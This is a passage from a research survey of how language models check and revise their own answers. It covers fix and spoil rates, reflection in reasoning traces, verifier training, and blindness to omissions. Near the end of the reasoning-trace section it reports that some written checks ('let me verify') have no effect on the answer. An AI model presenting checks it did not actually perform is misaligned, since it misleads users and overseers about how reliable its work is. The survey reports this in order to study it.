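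The results for sudoku were less predictable. Checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one, at least for large grids, yet most models gained nothing from checking their own answers to small four-by-four puzzles. Only the largest models improved, one of them from 9% to 26%. A task that is easy to check in principle helps only if the model can do the checking. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen maths being checked in their training data but not sudoku.

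More recent evidence suggests that the claim about facts is too strong. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training. It reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce a fact before they lost the ability to verify it. Song and colleagues may have found no gap because their models knew most of the facts either well or not at all, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

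Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. By multiplying these two rates, they calculate that if one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one, the model will accept only the right one 70% of the time. This assumes that the two verdicts are independent. The figure would be too high if GPT 5.4 tends to reject right scores and accept wrong ones on different games.

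The experimenters planted the wrong scores, so these results do not show that GPT 5.4 could catch half-remembered scores of its own. Gemma, for example, detected planted errors more easily than its own.

A model that can give the right answer may still accept a wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now false. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this with the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten. Such a model will not often write the outdated answer, but if it does, checking from memory is unlikely to reveal the error.

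### Repeated revision as a two-rate process

So far the second look has only judged or filtered answers. If a model revises them, it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right, b the share of right answers that a revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. After one round:

next accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Revision helps if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means that (1 − a)f must be greater than ab. The two are equal when:

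b = f(1 − a) / a

An accurate model has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil, so spoiling even a small share of them can cancel the gain from revision. In one set of maths experiments, reported in Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors. Spoiling about 1.1% of its right answers would cancel that gain. Another model, with 66.4% accuracy, fixed 26.8% of its errors, so it could spoil about 13.6% of its right answers before its accuracy fell. Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same accounting but expresses the threshold as a multiplier. For revision to help at 75% accuracy, the share of errors fixed must be more than 3 times the share of right answers spoiled. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times as large, so a model that spoils more than about 5% of its right answers will become less accurate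 even if it fixes every error.

If b and f stay the same in every round, we can also work out where repeated revision leads. Accuracy stops changing when a = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f. This gives ab = (1 − a)f, and therefore:

limit = f / (b + f)

The starting accuracy does not appear in this formula. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − b − f. If b is 5% and f is 20%, accuracy moves a quarter of the remaining way towards 80% each round, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse.

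Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this theory in slightly different notation and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for a range of models and tasks. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to different values between 0% and 100%, it always converged to about the same final accuracy. This limit, which they call an upper bound, can be lower than the starting accuracy, as it was when they prompted Llama 3 with "Are you sure?" on maths problems, which made it abandon too many right answers.

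The two rates depend on the task as much as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how models revise their answers to logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, and to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The paper's counts imply these rates for DeepSeek V3.1.

| Task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoilt (b) | Limit |
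|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 22% |

The rise in exam accuracy to 20% after one round is weak evidence that DeepSeek detected its errors. A model that guessed again at random among five options would fix 20% of its wrong answers and change 80% of its right ones to wrong ones, which would also bring its accuracy to 20%. DeepSeek's rates were close to these. On the logic puzzles, however, it kept nearly all of its right answers and fixed most of the wrong ones, which it could hardly have done without telling them apart.

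The theory's weakest assumption is that f stays constant. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer in each round, so its chance of correcting a particular answer could not depend on earlier rounds. They also found that the average rates for Llama 3 barely changed over several rounds. But if some errors are much easier to fix than others, the model will fix the easy ones first and f will fall. Suppose a model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and has a 50% chance per round of fixing half of its errors but no chance of fixing the rest. It will fix 25% of its errors in the first round, so f starts at 25%. If f stayed there, the model would fix 58% of its errors in three rounds and eventually all of them. Instead, it will fix 44% in three rounds and never more than 50%.

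Li's results allow a rough test of this. If each round had the same independent chance of fixing any error, the three models in that study should have fixed 42%, 61% and 64% of their errors within three rounds. They fixed 20%, 68% and 61%. The prediction fails only for the most accurate model, which made almost no progress after the first round, as we would expect if most of its remaining errors were stable. But that model made only 30 errors, and the repeated procedure differed from the single revision, so the comparison is only suggestive.

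Averages can also mislead when the mix of questions changes. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's solution, and used the two rates to predict its new accuracy. When the mix of problems was similar, predictions from average rates were off by less than one percentage point. When all the problems had the same level of complexity, the typical error rose to about 7 points, and using separate rates for each level roughly halved it.

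*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors into detectable and blind ones instead of using a single fix rate for all of them. In its equations, correction removes a fixed share of the detectable errors in each round, and blind errors decline only if what the model learns from those corrections carries over to them. In its simulation, 10.3% of answers began as detectable errors and 33.4% as blind ones, and the total error rate settled at 24.9%. Without the carry-over, it would have settled at 33.4%. A model that only revises its answers, with no further training, has no obvious source of such carry-over.

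Accuracy figures alone can't show which of these accounts is right, because all of them predict that improvement will level off, as it usually does. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was mostly flat after the first of five rounds. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they repeatedly asked models to make their answers less toxic or biased. They kept the whole conversation in the model's context, not just the last answer, and attribute the plateau to a fall in the model's uncertainty, which makes its answers vary less.

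To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to record which answers change. If a model spoils 5% of its right answers (b) and fixes 20% of its wrong ones (f) in each round, then at its limit of 80% it will still spoil 4 answers in every 100 and fix 4 others per round. If the remaining errors are stable, the same answers will stay wrong. Scores from a single round are also ambiguous unless the changes are recorded. In an experiment that Reitich reanalysed, GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. The model may have spoilt 8 right answers and fixed nothing, or spoilt 17 and fixed all 9 of its errors.

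## Experiments that ask or train a model to check its own answers

Researchers were asking language models to criticize and revise their own answers by 2022, and two methods published in 2023 produced better results than a single attempt. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, often several times. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed at a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads the note before trying again.

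Later that year, Huang and colleagues objected that some of the gains depended on an answer key. In some experiments, revision stopped as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. When the key was no longer used to decide when to stop, accuracy on reasoning problems fell. Tyen and colleagues found that models struggled to locate a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often fix it if told where it was. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the conflicting results in 2024 and attributed them largely to differences in feedback and prompts. Some studies gave the model outside help. Others compared a careful revision prompt with a careless first prompt, which left easy errors to fix.

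Huang and colleagues titled their paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. That is no longer true in general, because newer models fix many of their errors on problems where they can test an answer against the question. The paper's warnings about answer keys and prompts still apply to several of the recent experiments.

### What a second pass fixes and spoils

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared self-correction methods on models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, using about 100 questions from each of seven test sets. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on all six sets where they tried it. When the model had no outside tools, Reflexion lowered average accuracy on five of six sets, by 10 to 19 percentage points. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six.

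The largest gain is hard to interpret. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally come with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests that many first answers failed because of something like incomplete output rather than faulty reasoning. A second pass can fix that without detecting any reasoning error.

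Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own answer, answers them and then revises. The model corrected 32% of its wrong answers on GPQA, 36% on the maths set AQUA, and 52% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. It changed 7% to 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the method corrects errors effectively with little misjudgment.

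But Claude had answered 81% of the AQUA questions and 88% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in the baseline test. If those scores also apply here, then for every 100 AQUA questions it would correct about 6.7 wrong answers and change 6.5 right answers to wrong ones. For HotpotQA, the figures would be about 6.1 and 5.9. Its score would rise substantially only on GPQA, where it started at 32% and would correct about 21 answers per 100 and spoil 3.

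DeepSeek-V3 gained little from any method. Tie and colleagues suggest that it already corrects itself while producing its first answer. Its high starting scores may be a simpler explanation, since its successor, V3.1, gained a good deal on harder tests.

Those harder tests come from the task-by-task analysis that Stav and colleagues published in June 2026. Five models answered a question, reread it together with their answer, and then gave a final answer. In the logic puzzles, the model had to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list was met. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some of them multiple-choice. The table gives the share of all questions on which each model corrected a wrong answer, then the share on which it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

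| Model | Logic puzzles | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% / 2.1% | 12.7% / 4.1% | 8.5% / 9.8% | 9.0% / 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% / 0% | 9.9% / 6.8% | 12.8% / 13.3% | 11.0% / 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% / 0.4% | 14.1% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 3.3% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% / 0.4% | 14.8% / 9.6% | 15.5% / 9.8% | 15.5% / 8.5% |
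| Gemini Pro (3 on most tests, 2.5 on the exam) | 3.0% / 0% | 1.8% / 0.4% | 4.0% / 2.9% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

There were 234 logic puzzles, so these percentages imply that the five models together corrected 212 of their 359 wrong answers and made only 7 of their 811 right ones wrong. Like DeepSeek, then, the other models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones on these puzzles. The task suits self-checking unusually well because the prompt told the models to go through the conditions one by one, and the question contained everything they needed to do this.

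On the exam, by contrast, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because the models had so few right answers to begin with.

Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it takes. Both scores correlated with the average gain in accuracy (0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means identical rankings). Models lost 4.3 points on recommending films, which scored low on both, and gained 10.1 points on counting objects, which takes little reasoning but is easy to check.

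The pattern has many exceptions. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The judges rated these puzzles harder to check than most of the other tasks. The task they rated easiest to check gained only 3.1 points.

The prompts may explain part of the correlation with reasoning. On the open BBEH questions, Stav and colleagues first instructed the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", then instructed it to go "straight to the reasoning" when revising. For some models, the revision may have been the first real chance to work the problem out, which would help most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. The study did not compare revision with asking again, so we can't say how much of the BBEH gain came from noticing errors.

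*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the broadest count, covering 29 models that anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school maths problems (GSM8K), and for 9 of 26 on questions about whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. Zhang warns that some of the run records are incomplete, so these totals are provisional.

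One of the largest gains again started from a suspiciously low score. Llama 3.1 8B went from 17% to 43% on the school maths problems, correcting 381 wrong answers and spoiling 44 right ones. The same model solved 82% of GSM8K problems in Tie and colleagues' baseline test, so it evidently performed well below its ability on Zhang's first prompt. Most of the gain probably came from a second chance to work through the problems.

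OLMo 3 7B had the opposite problem and never changed an answer, so it had 533 of the 1,319 maths problems right both before and after checking. It explicitly chose to keep 869 answers, so at least 336 of those were wrong.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same answers to the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral wording lowered it least. The more forcefully an instruction told the models to switch, the more right answers they changed to wrong ones, and the extra wrong answers they corrected did not make up for this. On medical questions, *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) found that repeated self-reflection brought modest gains on one test set and little or no benefit on two others.

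### Reflection inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often check their own work without being asked, with remarks such as "wait, let me check" in their written working, called a trace.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths tests. They had another language model mark every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the models' text but raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

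Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found much the same when models rechecked intermediate results, which they confirmed about 85% to 95% of the time.

These percentages make reflection look worse than it is, because most of the first answers were right and a good check should confirm a right answer. A more useful measure is the net share of first-answer errors that reflection removed. The percentages in brackets here give this share for two of Kang and colleagues' models, calculated from their accuracy figures.

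| Maths test | Qwen3-8B, first to final accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first to final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% to 82.1% (2%) | 89.6% to 90.0% (4%) |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% to 70.8% (9%) | 85.8% to 86.2% (3%) |
| AMC | 91.6% to 92.8% (14%) | 96.4% to 95.8% (a net loss) |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% to 80.3% (28%) | 78.4% to 82.6% (19%) |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% to 97.4% (67%) | 95.2% to 98.4% (67%) |

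Reflection removed two-thirds of the errors on MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, but less than a tenth of those on the hard AIME competition problems. Errors on easy problems may more often be slips, and errors on hard ones may more often come from choosing a wrong approach. That would explain the difference, but Kang and colleagues did not sort the errors by type.

The MATH-500 figure may also be too high. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of the answers that the marking model had picked out. If some of the other 6% were half-finished results, they appear in the table as errors that the model later corrected. Because only 5% to 8% of first answers were wrong, a few such cases would raise the figure considerably.

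*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It compares the first full solution in a trace with the alternatives the model explored next, and reports that later solutions spoil a right first solution far more often than they fix a wrong one. But its percentages leave out every case in which both solutions were right, so the reported rate of spoiling, up to 21.2%, is not the chance that a right answer gets spoiled. That chance would be much lower if most first solutions were right. The figures do show that later solutions rarely fixed a wrong first one, doing so between about 1% and 8% of the time.

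For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they found almost three times as many solutions spoilt as fixed, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small rise in accuracy for the same model and test. Kang and colleagues compared the model's first answer with its final one. This is the better measure of whether reflection helps the user, because a model can explore a wrong alternative and still return to its original answer.

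Jiang and colleagues also inserted a remark into Qwen3-8B's traces saying that an earlier step contained an error. When the remark came during the model's first solution, the model corrected the error in 67% of cases and changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 32%. When it came during later solutions, the model changed only the wording in 64% of cases and refused to correct the error in 31%. Tyen and colleagues found that models can fix an error once someone points it out, but this may depend on how much the model has already built on the error.

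A change of approach is more drastic than a recheck. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines such changes in more than a million traces from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. About 6% of traces contained one, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. The change itself may not have done harm, because a model is more likely to change approach when its solution is already going wrong. Telling the models to reconsider after a complete answer raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points, but a second attempt at the problem could account for some of that gain.

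A model that writes "let me verify" has not necessarily verified anything, because some written checks appear to have no effect on its answer. In one example from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), a model wrote out a check of a trigonometry answer, and altering the check changed the model's confidence in the answer by less than a billionth. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 reasoning steps that it had flagged as empty, and the model's preferred answer did not change during any of them.

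### Training a model to check itself

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward normally depends only on whether the final answer is right. Kang and colleagues tested two models before and after this training. The accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the accuracy gained from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

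Examples of successful correction didn't help either. Kang and colleagues trained two other models on worked solutions and varied the share that contained a corrected error from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

Other researchers have rewarded correction or checking directly. In SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, a model attempts each problem twice and earns a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, use a simpler procedure that rewards only the model's verdict on its answer. One round of training goes as follows:

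1. The model attempts 128 maths problems eight times each, which gives 1,024 answers.
2. A program compares each answer with the answer key and labels it right or wrong.
3. The program discards unusable answers, along with every problem that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest it selects 128 answers from a variety of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model reads each problem with the selected answer and judges whether the answer is right. It does this eight times for each answer.
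5. Each verdict that matches the label earns a reward.
6. Training makes the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The size of the adjustment in the last step depends on:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one verdict, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the eight verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so A is +0.58 for each correct verdict and −1.73 for each incorrect one. If all eight are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that answer.

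This procedure therefore teaches the model most about answers that it sometimes judges correctly. An answer that it misjudges every time has no direct effect on what it learns. The third step also removes the problems that the model always gets wrong, which Chen and colleagues consider too hard to be useful. Many of the model's stable errors will be on these problems.

Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way and tested how well they judged another model's maths solutions. The smallest model's share of correct verdicts rose from 46% to 62%, while ordinary training on solving problems left it at 46%. The largest model's share rose from 64% to 70%, but ordinary training alone raised it to 69%. Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check them. Their results support this for the two smaller models but hardly for the largest.

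The models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. Their checking was modestly useful in practice. Combining the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers with a majority vote over those answers raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on Olympiad Bench and 3.4 on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is one extra problem.

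*REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when the draft is unreliable. Its main achievement was that reflection spoiled only 22 of 2,454 correct drafts (0.9%). Reflection also fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11%).

### Checking one's own proofs

A program can check a numerical answer against an answer key, but a proof has no final number, and its conclusion can be right even when its steps are faulty. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used mathematicians' judgments instead of an answer key. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

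They began by training that checker, called the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier listed the problems it found in each proof and scored it, earning more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'. But it could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, also on experts' ratings, to judge whether the faults listed in the verifier's critiques were real. After they added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the second checker's average rating of the critiques' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

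They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If the response has the required format, the reward is:

R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the second checker's rating of the self-assessment. If a proof is worthless (s = 0), the reward is 0 when the model gives it full marks and 0.24 when the model gives it 0 and describes the faults accurately. A rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing its errors before it finishes, but it still gains by admitting errors it can't repair.

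Working with up to 64 candidate proofs at a time and checking each one 64 times, the trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem completely, it typically identified the genuine faults in its proof, but they give no detection or false-alarm rate for this.

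### Where the reward comes from

The models that Chen, Shao and their colleagues trained can check an answer without help, but they learned to do so from labels that came from an answer key in one case and from mathematicians in the other. With this kind of training, the outside check happens before the model is used. The training can teach a model what errors tend to look like and which steps to recheck, but it adds no information about the particular answer being checked. A model that treats a fathom as five feet will keep approving $900 for the harbour master's rope unless a training problem exposed that mistake.

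If this is right, removing the outside check from training should remove most of the benefit. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) roughly tests this, although it trained models to solve problems rather than judge answers. A model that scored 45.5% on MATH-500 before training was trained for five rounds on its own solutions to school maths problems, then tested on MATH-500 again.

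| Solutions the model trained on | Best score in five rounds | Score after the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Those with the right final answer | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Those that a majority vote supported | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Those with the right answer that also passed checks on the reasoning | 51.2% | 51.2% |

Without any filter, the model ended up worse than it began. Filtering by both the answer and the reasoning gave the best result, and it was the only one of the four methods whose score was still rising in the last round. Filtering by majority vote also helped. Since a vote normally needs no answer key, a model can apparently learn something from its own consistency. The gain from voting peaked in the second round, which makes sense if voting removes errors that vary between samples and reinforces those that recur.

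The last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training are a harder case for the claim, because Shao and colleagues stopped using human scores and labelled new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof many times, and a low score stood only if the second checker confirmed enough of the reported faults. These rounds are not a counterexample, because both checkers had been trained on mathematicians' scores, and the automatic labels extended that outside check. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

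An outside check can also help without changing the model. Zhang trained a small separate program on answers with known labels to predict which answers the model should revise. Qwen2.5 7B answered 81% of the yes-or-no questions correctly at first, 72% after revising every answer, and 86% when it revised only the answers the program chose. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, partly because the records don't show that the test questions were fully separate from those used in training.

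### Tasks without an answer key

Self-checking would be most valuable on tasks without an answer key, such as judging a business plan or summarizing a dispute. Little is known about whether the trained skill carries over to these tasks. Chen and colleagues tested it only on maths.

Some evidence suggests that checking carries over from one subject to another. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained to use tools over many steps was better at judging its full reasoning than models trained on other single subjects. It scored 95.3 on AIME problems and 81.1 on GPQA. These scores don't distinguish detecting errors from approving everything, because a model that solves 95% of the problems and approves every answer would be right about its own answers 95% of the time. The same paper found that training on a task tends to make models better at judging their final answers but can make them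 worse at judging the reasoning behind those answers.

The ability to do a task also carries over unevenly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that rewards from an automatic checker improved open-ended work such as conversation only up to a point, whatever prompts the model trained on. Further gains required a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of a response. The paper measured how well models did the work, not how well they checked it, but its results give little reason to expect that practice on maths alone will produce a good critic of essays.

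Developers can also try to build a substitute for an answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained models to follow instructions by having one language model write a checklist for each request and another judge whether the response met it. This greatly improved instruction following without access to the true requirements, although training with those requirements and an exact checker still scored highest. A checklist suits requests with explicit conditions, such as a word limit or a required heading. It helps less when the hard part is knowing what a good answer would contain, because the model that writes the checklist may lack the same knowledge.

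Researchers can't easily settle the question by experiment. To count the errors a model misses, they need to know which of its answers are wrong, so they have to test it on tasks that have an answer key and hide the key from the model. They can't do this for tasks on which experts disagree.

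## Which types of error models catch and miss

An overall correction rate can hide large differences between types of error. A model that fixes half of its errors might fix every arithmetic slip and no misreadings.

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to diagnose the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, and sorted the diagnoses into 17 categories. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by leaving out something the task required, then miscalculation. Misunderstanding the task ranked fifth and factual errors eleventh. The ranking depends partly on the choice of test sets, and it doesn't show which errors the models could have detected.

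To compare how well models detect different types of error, researchers usually inject errors of a known type into a text. The results may overstate how well models detect their own errors. Gemma, for example, recognized injected wrong answers more easily than its own.

### Slips: when the numbers agree

A model can check a sum by redoing it or by seeing whether the numbers in the solution agree with each other. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) found that four small models relied heavily on the second method.

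One study tested four models on word problems that add two single-digit numbers. Each correct solution gave the sum and then repeated it as the final answer. In the faulty versions, either the sum or the final answer was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models had to say whether each solution was valid, and they scored a point only if they both rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 60%, and the other three models scored between 86% and 99%.

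When the same wrong number appeared in both places, so that Jane had 16 apples, Qwen's score fell to 12%. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, and approving everything would score zero, so Qwen must have approved nearly all of these errors. The other models also had serious difficulty with these errors.

Yet all four models gave the right sum every time they had to produce it. To find out why this didn't help, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which internal components affected the verdict. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In the lower and middle layers, the researchers found heads that responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched those of the final answer. When they replaced the activity of six of these heads with activity recorded on a solution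 whose numbers didn't match, Qwen's verdicts changed.

The correct sum appeared only in higher layers, after the comparison. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

Comparing the digits in an answer will catch a copying slip, but not a calculation slip that the rest of the answer builds on. If a model works out that a harbour master needs 216 feet of rope and then writes 261, the two numbers don't match. But if it multiplies 36 by 6, gets 261 and uses 261 from then on, the later numbers all match the wrong result. Written solutions usually build each step on the last, so this check will miss many calculation slips.

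These results may not apply to current models. The four in the study had at most 3.8 billion parameters and had to give a verdict immediately. A model that writes out its check can put "5 + 8 = 13" into the text and then compare the 13 with the 16. This may be one reason reflection removed two-thirds of first-answer errors on the easiest of Kang and colleagues' maths tests.

### Lapses: finding what is missing

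To find an omission, a checker normally has to work out what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed this need by giving models both the original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. *AbsenceBench* scored the lists by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others.

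The best of the 14 models at finding deletions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and most scored below 50%. Fu and colleagues also had three models find inserted lines from Harry Potter. These models found about 99.5% of the insertions in poems and at least 86% in code changes. For deletions, they scored between 30% and 74% on poems and no more than 40% on code. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a line from a children's novel stands out in a computer program even without the original.

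Fu and colleagues suggest that models can't easily direct attention to a gap, because it contains nothing to attend to. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when they marked each gap with a placeholder, which supports this explanation. But a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, has largely overcome the problem on two of the three kinds of document. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which reran the test, reports that it scored 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but on code changes only 23% with a general prompt and 45% with one that directed it to the changed lines.

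A model reviewing its own work rarely has a complete copy to compare it with, so it must often decide from a source what the output should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations that they had corrected against the transcripts. They deleted a fact from some notes and added or altered a fact in others. A language model judge then read each note with its transcript.

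Across eight judge designs, the probability of ranking a flawed note below its intact version was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations, but 50% to 63% for omissions, where random guessing would give 50%. The design that ranked omissions best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a d' of only about 0.13, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart.

Different wording, repeated votes and automated prompt searches brought little improvement. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, because it could then check the note for each one. A multi-step version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions separated the two kinds of note about equally well (d' of about 1.2), so the single prompt caught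 more omissions mainly because it flagged notes more readily. Without an allowance for reasoning, the single prompt ranked only 55% of the omission pairs correctly.

Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both methods failed when the note restated the omitted fact elsewhere, for instance when it left out the examination findings but still cited them in the conclusion.

People may not share this weakness when they review someone else's text. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors. In Allwood's study, by contrast, people seemed to miss most of the steps they had skipped themselves.

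A judge that lacks the source can miss omissions, and revising outputs in response to its feedback can also make them worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examined judges that could not see the material an output had to respect. After a system revised its outputs in response to such a judge, they were worse on two of three sets of texts, and the loss on the third was within chance variation. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for the missing source.

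### Why review tends to leave omissions in place

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why reviewers miss omissions. A reviewer can question each item on a list, but can notice a missing item only by thinking of it, which the list's writer failed to do. Even a reviewer who judges individual items perfectly can't be sure that a list is complete without examining every candidate outside it or knowing how many items it should have.

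Suppose a list should contain twelve items but has only eight of them, plus two wrong ones. A perfect check of the listed items will remove the wrong ones, but the list will still lack four items, and repeating the check will not add them.

Chen and colleagues took lists of synonyms, added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, and gave the lists to models to correct. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. A version with 72 billion parameters restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five extra words for each list that was already complete, compared with about one for the smaller models. Some of those extra words may have been valid, because the reference dictionary leaves out some synonyms.

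In a clearer task, GPT-5.1 saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", so it could check every candidate. It caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the omissions, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the difference for omissions is within the margin of error of zero. The subtraction probably understates the model's ability to detect both types of error, because any unnecessary edit counts as a false alarm, while a hit requires naming the right word.

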